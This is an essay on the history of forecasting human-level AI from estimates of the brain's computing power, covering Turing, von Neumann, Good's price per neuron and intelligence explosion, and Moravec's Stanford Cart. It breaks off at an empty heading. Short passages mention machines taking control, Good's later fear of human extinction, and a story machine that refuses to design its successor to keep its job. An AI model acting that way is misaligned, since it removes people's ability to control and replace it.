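# Good, Moravec and the use of the human brain's computing power to forecast machine intelligence

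## What it means to compare a brain with a computer

Since the 1960s, forecasters have used the brain-scale argument to try to predict when artificial intelligence will reach human level. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, follow the falling price of computers, and look for the year when a laboratory or a household will be able to afford a machine that does as much. They expect machines of human ability around then. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, estimated the price of a brain-sized machine in the 1960s, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, rated the brain at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) in 1998.

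Unlike a computer, a brain has no rated speed, so anyone who wants to measure both on one scale must first decide what in the brain to count.

### Units for brains and units for machines

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other cells, mostly on branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. At the end of the axon, the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next cell. This junction is called a synapse. Neuroscientists often reduce its strength to a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of the cells on either side.

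The usual estimate for the human brain, 86 billion neurons (roughly 10^11), comes from a 2009 count of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, showed that four brains can only narrow the average to between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later count of five women's brains gave 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the 86 billion figure. Each neuron has thousands of synapses, so the brain has somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.

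Firing rates are harder to estimate. Soon after the transistor was invented, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch estimated that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, with an average nearer 20. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected later estimates of the average, which ranged from about 1 to 200 spikes a second, and thought many of them too high.

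Most estimators multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate, which gives the number of spikes that cross synapses each second. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle took 10^15 synapses and 10 impulses a second and got 10^16. Estimators must also decide how many computer operations each crossing is worth, and this choice can affect the result more than the other figures do. Robert Freitas, a writer on nanotechnology, began in 1996 with only 10^13 synapses, reached 10^14 bits per second, and then divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers handled 64 bits at a time. His estimate for the brain was about 10^12 operations per second, four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) below Merkle's.

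An instruction is one elementary step that a processor carries out, such as adding the numbers in two memory locations. Moravec measures speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. More recent writers prefer FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers that a machine does each second. The two units are not interchangeable, but forecasters who work to the nearest order of magnitude tend to treat them as if they were. The first five speeds below are from the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a 2009 essay whose title stands for "human equivalent processing power". The last two are Carlsmith's, in FLOP/s.

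| Machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| A person with pencil and paper | 10^-2 |
| ENIAC, 1940s | under 10^4 |
| Classic Macintosh | 3 × 10^5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, about 1977 | 10^8 |
| Top-end personal computer, 2007 | 10^11 |
| V100 graphics processor, 2020 (about $10,000) | 10^14 |
| Fugaku supercomputer, 2020 (about $1 billion) | 4 × 10^17 |

Memory is a separate quantity, measured in bits (binary digits), and a fast machine can have far too little of it. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, about 10^17 bits, so his program had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every time step.

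### The three premises

Written out, the brain-scale argument has three parts.

1. The brain does about N operations per second.
2. A machine that does N operations per second becomes affordable in year Y.
3. Human-level AI arrives near year Y.

The third claim is about how soon people will find the right programs once they have the machine, and it does not follow from the other two.

The *HEPP* essay is a convenient place to watch the premises come apart, because its author tried three values of N. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted enough power to copy the brain neuron by neuron, about 10^16. Moravec wanted only enough to do the same jobs, which the essay averages to 10^13.5. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky maintained that existing computers would do, which in 2007 meant a personal computer at 10^11. The author took computers at a fixed price to gain 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade, so each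 order of magnitude in N costs four years. Kurzweil's N then becomes affordable in the late 2020s and Minsky's was affordable already, a spread of two decades from a disagreement about premise 1 alone. (The dispute over how many neurons there are, on the same arithmetic, is worth about ten months.)

Premise 2 can be false even if N is correct. The author had expected a $1,000 machine of Moravec's size around 2020. By 2009, graphics processors capable of about 2 teraflops (2 × 10^12 FLOP/s) sold for roughly $500, and a hobbyist could already afford a machine of Moravec's size. No human-level AI followed, so either Moravec's N was too low or premise 3 was false for that N. On Minsky's view, premise 3 must be false because we have the hardware but lack the ideas.

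A forecast can also get the year right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a forecaster sets N a thousand times too high, which makes the hardware date twelve years too late. If programmers happen to need twelve years after adequate machines appear, human-level AI arrives in the predicted year, but this success is no evidence that the forecaster's N was correct.

### Copying the brain and matching it

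Kurzweil and Moravec measured different things. Emulation means copying the brain's workings in detail, cell by cell or finer, while functional equivalence means achieving the same results as a piece of brain, by any method.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how detailed the emulation has to be. Carlsmith reports Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates: 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for a model that includes the cells' chemistry, and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, attendees favoured something between 10^18 and 10^25, though people who attend such workshops are not a random sample.

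Functional equivalence cannot require more computing power than the least demanding emulation that works, because that emulation already does everything the brain does. It usually requires less, since an emulation reproduces every detail of the original, including those the task doesn't need. Arithmetic is the extreme case. A person might need half a minute to add two five-digit numbers. An emulation running at 10^16 operations per second would use 3 × 10^17 operations to do the same sum, while an ordinary program needs one instruction.

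It is much less clear how far this applies to seeing or understanding speech. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If so, a machine that could do everything a human brain can do could not run on much less computing power than the brain uses.

Functional estimates are also limited, because they need a piece of brain whose job is known and for which somebody has written a program. The estimator multiplies the computing power that program uses by a scaling factor to cover the rest of the brain. There are few pieces to choose from, because neuroscientists mostly do not know what task a given circuit performs outside the senses and the control of movement. The program may also use more computing power than the task requires. Some recent neural-network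 models of cells in the retina imply totals for the brain above Carlsmith's main range, so the comparison justifies "usually" but not "always".

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Even if N is a correct estimate of the brain's computing power, the brain is poor evidence for the strongest claim one could make about N, which is that no slower machine, however well programmed, could match a person. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when the only known example is an old one across the same river. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but not whether a better engineer could manage with a tenth of them.

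Sufficiency given the right software is easier to defend. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough in this sense, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He added that none of this implied that such systems were coming soon. Premise 3 requires the much stronger claim that affordable hardware will lead to the right software within a few years.

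Lack of computing speed can hardly be the main obstacle to simulating the nematode worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and a modern computer can easily run a model at that level of detail. Biologists have had the wiring diagram since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

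Another view is that fast hardware merely helps, because researchers with spare computing power can try out crude schemes and learn from them. Moravec (1978) took this view in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, writing that "with enough power anything will fly". The claim is plausible, but it does not tell us when machines will become intelligent, because more speed would help below N as well as above it.

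### Turing's storage estimate

Turing (1950) made the first well-known numerical comparison of a brain with a computer. He compared their memory, though he did not think hardware was the main difficulty. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 bits of memory would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

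Turing's figure of 10^9 bits is a guess at how little of the brain's storage the imitation game requires. He cited estimates of the brain's total storage that ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits and leaned towards the low end. He supposed that most of this capacity held visual impressions and that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game took more than 10^9 bits, at any rate against a blind man. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000 bits, and he thought 10^7 bits practicable with existing techniques.

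Turing thought that speed was probably adequate already, since the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. This is the weak point of the passage, because it compares the speed of single parts and ignores how many there are. McCulloch remarked that ENIAC had some 10,000 tubes and no more relays than a flatworm, compared with about ten billion in a human head. A machine with a millionth as many parts as the brain, each a thousand times faster, would still have only a thousandth of the brain's computing power. Turing could have answered that the game needs only a small part of the brain, but he did not do the calculation.

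Turing thought the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. They would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits, about enough to fill the store. He found this unattractive and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it instead.

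Turing therefore accepted a version of premise 1, in bits of storage, and then set his requirement well below the brain's total. He assumed that engineers would supply the memory, without naming a price. He predicted a date but did not derive it from the growth of hardware, so he did not make the inference in premise 3. His idea of success was also functional. To the objection that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not, he replied that the computer need only give the right sort of answer. For example, if it were imitating an analogue calculating machine asked for the value of pi, it could choose at random among numbers near 3.14.

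### Von Neumann's comparison of components

The mathematician John von Neumann made the comparison that Turing had skipped. In *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), a set of lectures he left unfinished when he died in 1957, he compared a neuron with a vacuum tube or transistor on each count separately.

| | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react and recover | about 10^-2 seconds | 10^-6 to 10^-7 seconds | machine, by 10^4 to 10^5 |
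| Volume per component | 10^-7 cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ (transistor) | brain, by 10^8 to 10^9 |
| Power per component | 10^-9 watts | 10^-1 watts (transistor) | brain, by 10^8 to 10^9 |

Dividing one advantage by the other, he concluded that for a given volume or power supply the brain's components perform about 10^4 times as many actions per second. He warned against relying on this figure, because many slow parts working at once cannot always be exchanged for a few fast ones working in turn when some steps need the results of others. He also doubted that the neuron was the right unit to count. If a cell responds to particular combinations of its synapses, the synapses are the basic components, and there are 10 to 100 times as many of them.

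Von Neumann's figures imply a speed for the whole brain, though he did not calculate it himself. He assumed 10^10 neurons, each able to respond about every 1.5 × 10^-2 seconds, which gives at most about 7 × 10^11 actions per second. Counting synapses raises that to between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13, and the upper figure is close to the 10^14 that Moravec reached forty years later by a different method.

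The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because an action of a component is not an instruction. The large computers in the book had about 10^4 active components that reacted in a millionth of a second, so counted the same way they performed up to 10^10 actions per second. A fast one did an arithmetical operation every 20 microseconds, or 5 × 10^4 per second. The two measures of the same machine's speed differ by more than five orders of magnitude.

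Von Neumann estimated the brain's memory at 2.8 × 10^20 bits by assuming that each of its 10^10 neurons takes in 14 bits per second, that a life lasts 2 × 10^9 seconds, and that the brain never truly forgets anything. A computer of the time held 10^5 to 10^6 bits, and the estimates for the brain that Turing cited were at most 10^15. McCulloch, who imagined memory as a file of snapshots taken ten times a second, had got 10^13. Little was known about where or how the brain stores anything, as von Neumann admitted, so these numbers mostly restate the assumptions behind them.

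He supplied the material for premise 1, with more caution than most of his successors. He addressed only the engineering half of premise 2: he expected components to operate in 10^-8 or 10^-9 seconds within another decade, but did not discuss what enough of them to match a brain would cost. He gave no date for machine intelligence. His argument about precision is also a problem for premise 3. He pointed out that nerve signals carry numbers to two or three decimal places, while computers of the day needed ten or twelve to keep errors from building up in long calculations. He inferred that the brain must work by much shorter chains of steps, in a language unlike ordinary mathematics, and nobody knew how to write programs in that language.

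## Good's price for a brain-sized machine, 1959 to 1966

Von Neumann compared neurons with transistors but never worked out what a brain's worth of transistors would cost. I. J. Good, a Cambridge mathematician, did so within a few years. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) records that he spent the war breaking ciphers at Bletchley Park, partly as the main statistician in a team that Turing led. Afterwards he taught briefly at Manchester, made a few suggestions for the computer there, and returned to secret work for the British government. He gave his price for a brain in the last of three texts he wrote between 1958 and 1964, and his figures changed over that period.

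### The lecture on perceptrons

In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, about a machine called the perceptron. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, wanted it to learn to tell shapes apart without anyone programming in the differences. Signals pass from a grid of sensory points, through random connections, to a layer of artificial neurons and on to a few output units. The experimenter trains the machine by strengthening the neurons that contributed to a correct response.

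There was little evidence that perceptrons worked. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and that nobody had properly reported the experiments. There was a rumour that a perceptron could distinguish squares from circles. Good supported the research anyway, because he thought engineers might be able to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, whereas a programmer has to analyse a piece of thinking before writing a program for it. He expected the eventual machine to combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks.

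The brain's size matters to anyone who wants to copy its structure. Good put the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 5 × 10^9 neurons, the whole brain at 10^10 and the nervous system at about 10^11. He saw the number of neurons in the cortex as an argument against success. In favour of success, he expected that within ten years electronic units would be small, inexpensive and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. He also argued that engineers could choose among designs intelligently, while evolution is wasteful and blind.

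He then guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone developed one in the next hundred years. He thought it more likely than not that someone would. Counting from the lecture, his guess means 1978, with a range from 1972 to 1988. He gave no calculation connecting these dates to the 10^10 neurons.

Good also said in the lecture that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", it could start designing a better one. Spread over 10^10 neurons, this would be one cent each, but he did not say that the machine would have that many. He thought that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a "critical size", so the period between having no very good machine and having a great many would be very short. He wanted people to keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers,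 partly because this would lengthen the transition and give everyone time to adapt.

### From a lizard to Newton

Good's next attempt appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962), an anthology that he edited himself. In the introduction, he explained that the book was for "partly-baked ideas", and that being stimulating and wrong is often better than being boring and right. His own essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, is best read in that spirit. In it, Good offered 1978 "for what it is worth" as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. He did not derive the date, and he may have carried over his old guess, since 1978 is exactly twenty years after the IBM lecture.

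In the essay, Good used the brain count to explain why he expected the machine to be expensive. He wrote that the human cortex has about 10^10 neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, whereas the lecture gave half as many neurons and 20 to 80 dendrites for each. He added that he might have overestimated the cost, since future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

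He did not say how much to take off for this, but the largest possible discount is easy to calculate. A component a million times as fast as a neuron could do the work of a million neurons by processing them in turn. Ten thousand components could then do the work of 10^10 neurons, though it would take a million if every dendrite had to be handled separately. The saving is smaller in practice, because the machine has to store each neuron's state while the component processes the others, and memory also cost money. Von Neumann's warning about replacing many slow parts with a few fast ones also applies.

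Good thought the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. In his view, the only reason a lizard cannot play draughts is its small brain. Someone who could build the lizard machine could probably build the equivalent of a human baby "at many times the expense", and a small percentage more would pay for a baby Newton or better. The builders would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

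He supported this with an argument from evolution. It took billions of years to produce a baby, only about a million of them in human form, so most of the design work was finished before humans existed. The argument treats the time evolution took as a measure of how hard a step is for an engineer, which it may not be. Evolution took far longer to produce the lizard than people took to write draughts programs, which already existed in 1962, so the measure is right at least in this case. The argument also assumes that a human brain is a lizard's brain with more of the same material.

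If both assumptions hold, progress beyond a lizard-level machine depends only on money. This is the closest Good came to premise 3, the claim that intelligence follows once the hardware is affordable. But the problem of building the lizard-level machine remains, and Good gave neither a price nor a date for that step.

In a note to the essay, Good reports that R. A. Fairthorne had told him privately that experiments on artificial neural networks may be very misleading when there are too few components, much as a scale model can mislead a mechanical engineer. A laboratory that starts with a small network therefore can't be sure from its success or failure whether a large one would work.

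He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case machines would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their output would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought there was probably no such ceiling.

### Ten dollars a neuron

The third text, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is the famous one. Good based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. It appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, which some bibliographies date to 1965 and others to 1966. Most of it is about memory and meaning, and only one sentence deals with the price. Good thought that engineers might be able to simulate every neuron "of a brain, and of a whole man" for a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron.

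At $10 per neuron, 10^11 dollars would buy 10^10 neurons. About a page later, however, Good says that the cortex has about five billion, which would cost only $50 billion. He was most likely pricing the whole brain, which he had put at 10^10 neurons in 1958. But then the words "and of a whole man" are an overstatement, since by the same set of figures a whole nervous system would cost a trillion dollars. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the brain would cost $860 billion.

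The ten-dollar price per neuron is even less certain than the count. Good named no circuit that could be made for that price, and said at the start that he would not discuss transistors or diodes. The price also has to cover the neuron's synapses. Good put these in the thousands for a cortical neuron, and mentioned that P. Mueller had recently suggested 300,000 at a conference. Ten dollars allows one cent per synapse if a neuron has a thousand of them, or a three-hundredth of a cent if it has 300,000, with nothing left for the rest of the neuron.

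Good knew that the wiring was a problem and proposed using radio instead. Many of the machine's elements might contain a tiny, very short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two neighbouring elements would be connected if they were tuned to the same or nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger. Each receiver would need numerous filters to pick up many frequencies at once. For ten dollars, the builder would therefore have to buy a miniature radio that could receive perhaps thousands of signals and learn which ones to rely on.

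The price also doesn't account for speed. Good was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and he estimated that they would probably be about a million times faster than the brain. If each of 10^10 artificial neurons ran at that rate, the machine could do up to a million times the brain's work. A hundred billion dollars would therefore buy either a machine with slow components or one with far more computing power than a brain. In 1962 he had suggested that fast components might lower the cost, but in the later paper he didn't reduce the ten dollars per neuron to reflect this.

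### What a millikeynes would buy

Good doubted that anybody would pay a hundred billion dollars. A writer named Carter had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and Good called this sum a keynes and used it as a unit. He thought it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a megakeynes, or a million keynes, because such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he thought people were unlikely to pay more than about a millikeynes, or 100 million pounds.

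From 1949 to 1967 the pound was worth $2.80, which gives the following amounts.

| | Keynes | Pounds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an ultraintelligent machine | 10^6 | 10^17 | 2.8 × 10^17 |
| Value of J. M. Keynes (at least) | 1 | 10^11 | 2.8 × 10^11 |
| Cost of 10^10 artificial neurons | 0.36 | 3.6 × 10^10 | 10^11 |
| Money likely to be forthcoming | 10^-3 | 10^8 | 2.8 × 10^8 |

At ten dollars per artificial neuron, the machine would cost about 357 times the $280 million its builders could expect to raise. That sum would buy 28 million neurons, or 0.28% of a brain. To build the whole brain with it, they would need to cut the price to 2.8 cents per neuron. Good remarked that even a millikeynes might be hard to obtain without first building the machine.

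Good argued that the money would be well spent even if the project was very likely to fail. A gamble is worth taking, on average, when the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost. With a cost of 10^-3 keynes and a value of 10^6 keynes, the project breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. At the full price of 0.36 keynes, it breaks even at about one in 2.8 million.

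Nobody in 1964 could have distinguished a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-million chance, or from no chance at all. With a payoff this large, the calculation justifies almost any scheme that is not strictly impossible, so it cannot help a funder with a single millikeynes choose between Rosenblatt's perceptrons and a larger conventional computer.

Good himself pointed out the more serious weakness, which is that the machine's value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant. Suppose a successful machine is worth plus one megakeynes with probability *q* and minus one megakeynes otherwise. Its expected value is then 2*q* − 1 megakeynes, which is positive only if *q* is above one half. Below that, every increase in the chance of success makes the project worse. So the case for paying depends almost entirely on *q*, which Good barely discusses in the paper, and hardly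 at all on the price of neurons.

The paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but Good later changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat reports finding an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

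### Why the machine had to be ultraparallel

Good called a machine with an enormous number of parts working at once "ultraparallel". The brain, he wrote, works in parallel "to an extent out of all proportion to any existing computer", and a machine's million-fold advantage in speed is not enough to make up for the brain's larger number of parts. He therefore thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be ultraparallel.

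Good did not write out the division, but it supports him. If one fast processor can replace at most a million neurons, a cortex of five billion needs at least 5,000 processors. If each synapse needs its own operation, and a neuron has a thousand synapses, the number rises to five million. In the paper's conclusions, Good guessed that only a machine with "millions of units capable of parallel operation" could compete with the brain, though he was thinking specifically of recall.

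Good was not worried about storage. He reckoned that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already hold that many. He thought it nearly magical how quickly people find the right statement from a few clues, and he doubted that a machine could do this easily unless it was ultraparallel. His other reason for wanting an ultraparallel machine was economic. A conventional computer uses only a few of its components at any moment, although the owner has paid for all of them.

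Good then raised an objection to his own conclusion. Neurons are unreliable, and some die during a person's life, yet the brain works extremely well, so it must rely partly on redundancy. In information theory, redundancy means sending more signals than a message needs, so that the message survives when some are lost. A machine made of reliable components could do without much of this. The brain might therefore perform far more operations per second than such a machine would need, and Good thought it "just possible" that the machine would not have to be ultraparallel.

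This objection also applies to the price. If, for example, the brain used a hundred neurons where one reliable component would do, 10^8 components would be enough, and at ten dollars each the price would fall to a billion dollars. That is still more than three times the millikeynes, but no longer hopeless. Good had priced a neuron-for-neuron emulation, then noticed that a functionally equivalent machine might be much cheaper.

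How much cheaper the machine could be depends on what kind of redundancy the brain has, and the 1958 lecture suggests that it may not consist of spare copies. Good compared the brain to a filing system called Zatocoding, in which each subject has its own random pattern of holes on a punched card. A card about several subjects carries all their patterns overlaid, so a single hole can serve many subjects. If ideas share neurons in this way, losing a few neurons does little harm to any one idea, even though all of them are in use. An engineer who removed 99 out of every 100 would lose most of what the network could hold.

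He mentioned evidence consistent with this view. Removing part of the human cortex may have little noticeable effect, but it tends to lower general intelligence. If part of the cortex were purely spare, intelligence should not fall until the spare tissue ran out. The evidence is weak, because surgeons remove damaged tissue from ill people, but it is a reason to expect a discount of less than a hundredfold.

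### A network that learns

Good assumed that an ultraparallel machine would contain a very large artificial neural network that could learn, since a machine with millions of units would be useless if somebody had to write instructions for each. An ordinary electronic computer would work alongside the network and handle the tasks people knew how to formalise. The computer and a large information-retrieval system might cost several million dollars, which Good thought would add little to the total.

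Good based his account of how the network would think on the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that an idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that excite one another and so keep firing for a while after the stimulus ends. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups of neurons that several assemblies share. When one assembly dies down, some of its subassemblies stay active and help determine which assembly comes next. He suggested that this lingering activity is the physical basis of what a person retains of a statement's meaning after forgetting its wording.

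Good also proposed a rule for learning. Each artificial synapse would have a fixed set of possible strengths. When a synapse helped to make a neuron fire or to stop it from firing, its strength would have a small probability of moving up one step. If the synapse went unused for long enough, its strength would have a small probability of moving down one step. The probabilities had to be small because so much of the network was active at once that the strengths would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

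People would teach the machine much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. Something like a robot's body would help, since a robot's activity is concrete. The machine would need to use ordinary language very well so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good did not think anyone had to solve the problems of meaning first, because the network might in effect learn semantics for itself, as children do.

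This makes premise 3 more plausible than it was under Turing's estimate of sixty programmers writing for fifty years. If the machine acquires its own program, the builders have much less to write and the hardware becomes the main expense. But Good added the condition that the builders must choose the network's parameters correctly. He expected them to find the right ones by successive approximation, through speculation, theory and experiment.

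Successive approximation means building a network, finding its faults and building another. Each full-sized attempt would cost a hundred billion dollars, and it is hard to see how they could afford that. They could experiment on small networks, but Fairthorne warned that small networks mislead. A programmer can change a simulated network without rebuilding anything, but in 1964 no computer could simulate a network anywhere near the necessary size.

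Good was less committed to neural networks than the paper suggests. Barrat quotes him recalling that he had thought them "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine.

### Twice the cost of a human

In August 1962 the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could, for double the cost, build an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever.

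If the extra money goes into neurons, the machine would have 2 × 10^10 of them and cost $200 billion. Good gave no argument for the claim in the paper. The claim is consistent with his 1962 essay, in which a baby Newton costs a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. If that is right, a 100% increase in cost ought to produce intelligence far beyond Newton's. But he had no evidence for the small percentage either.

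The same essay gives the best reason to doubt the claim. In a note to the sentence about Newton, Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation" and become mentally unbalanced, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. This would explain why genius is allied to madness, and why people as a whole are not much more intelligent than they are. If the human brain is already near that limit, a machine twice its size would cost twice as much and work less well.

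Good preferred other explanations. He suggested that geniuses and madmen are often maltreated in their youth, which could account for the link between them. The size of the brain may be limited because neurons are already as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and the head is as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy. The body may also be about as tall as its bones can support. None of these limits applies to a machine, which does not have to walk and can be large enough to fill a building.

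This answer removes one piece of evidence for an organisational limit but does not show there is no such limit. If skulls and bones stopped the brain from growing, nobody has seen what a well-designed brain of twice the size would do.

Comparisons with other species give Good little support here. In the lecture, Good said that the chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as the human one. In the later paper, Good cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. Chimpanzees fall far short of human intelligence and whales have not obviously surpassed it, so on these figures the arrangement of neurons must matter at least as much as their number.

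Good could reply that he was doubling a machine whose arrangement already worked. That is a fair reply to the objection about whales, but it doesn't address the problem in his own note, that an arrangement that works for 10^10 neurons might not work for 2 × 10^10. Good's "fairly probable" seems too confident to me, even for a speculative paper.

### The intelligence explosion

Good's reply to Bowden depends on what happens after the doubling. An ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided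 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) puts the idea's forerunners in order. In lectures of 1949, von Neumann described a critical size for machines that build other machines. Below that size each generation is simpler than the last, and above it the process can become explosive. In 1951 Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and eventually to take control. The 1958 lecture already used the word "explosion" and the idea of a critical size, but philosophers cite the later paper. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits it with the basic argument.

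Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

A harder problem is that the definition compares the machine with any one man, while a new computer is the work of many. Suppose designing the next machine takes a thousand engineers ten years, or 10,000 years of work. A single machine somewhat better than the best of them, but no faster at thinking, would need thousands of years. If it thought a million times as fast as a person, it would need less than four days.

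The explosion therefore depends on how fast the machine thinks, which the ten-dollar price left open. Builders could save money by using fast components that each do the work of many neurons in turn, but the machine would then think at something like human speed. Using one fast component per neuron might produce the explosion, but would cost the full hundred billion dollars. Even then, somebody would have to fund and manufacture each new design, which takes time however fast the designer thinks. In 1962 Good had addressed the funding problem by supposing that the machine's successor would be far more economical.

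### A date without a price curve

In the conclusions of the 1966 paper, Good judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This forecast was much more cautious than the guess of 1978, since it allowed another 22 years and claimed only a better than even chance.

The paper contains one hint of a timetable. Good expected that by about 1980 there would be great advances in miniaturisation, and that people working very closely with computers would achieve feats impressive enough to attract large grants for building the machine. He did not say how far the price of a neuron would have fallen by then. By 1970, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, he argued that even a small chance of having the machine soon made the consequences worth discussing, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards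 by 1980.

Good made a brain-scale argument about cost. He based the machine's size on the number of neurons in the brain, which is a version of premise 1, although he counted parts rather than operations per second. His premise 3 was the learning network. He left out premise 2, since he never worked out what year the machine would become affordable.

Good had nearly everything he needed to forecast a date from the price. The price had to fall by a factor of 357, or about 2.6 orders of magnitude, to come within a millikeynes. At 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade, the rate that the *HEPP* essay assumed for computers much later, this would have taken ten years and given a date of 1974, earlier than any central date he ever proposed. Moravec, not Good, drew the price curves and read dates from them, in the following decade.

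## Moravec's million-fold gap and McCarthy's reply, 1976

In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, estimated when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become affordable. He took up the question because his robot needed hours to cross a room.

### The Stanford Cart

The robot, known as the Cart, was an electric vehicle the size of a card table, with a television camera. Stanford engineers had built it in the early 1960s to study how people on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. Moravec (1980) describes in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* how he got it to steer itself around obstacles by comparing pictures taken from different positions. The finished Cart advanced about a metre every ten to fifteen minutes, and a 20-metre indoor course took it about five hours. It spent most of that time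 standing still while a computer analysed the pictures.

The computer was a PDP-10, the standard machine for AI research at the time. The laboratory's model had cost about half a million dollars new, executed roughly a million instructions per second, and served many users at once. Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, complains that his program took several minutes over each picture, even though he had written it to compute no more than it needed. He often had to run it on tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped. He could not try many of his other ideas because they would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower.

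Moravec's adviser was John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) remembers him joking that human-level AI would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec recalls that he first wrote up the opposite view in 1974. In the version that McCarthy answered, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the brain had a million times the computing power of computers, and predicted that falling prices could close the gap in about ten years.

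### Clever animals and underpowered aeroplanes

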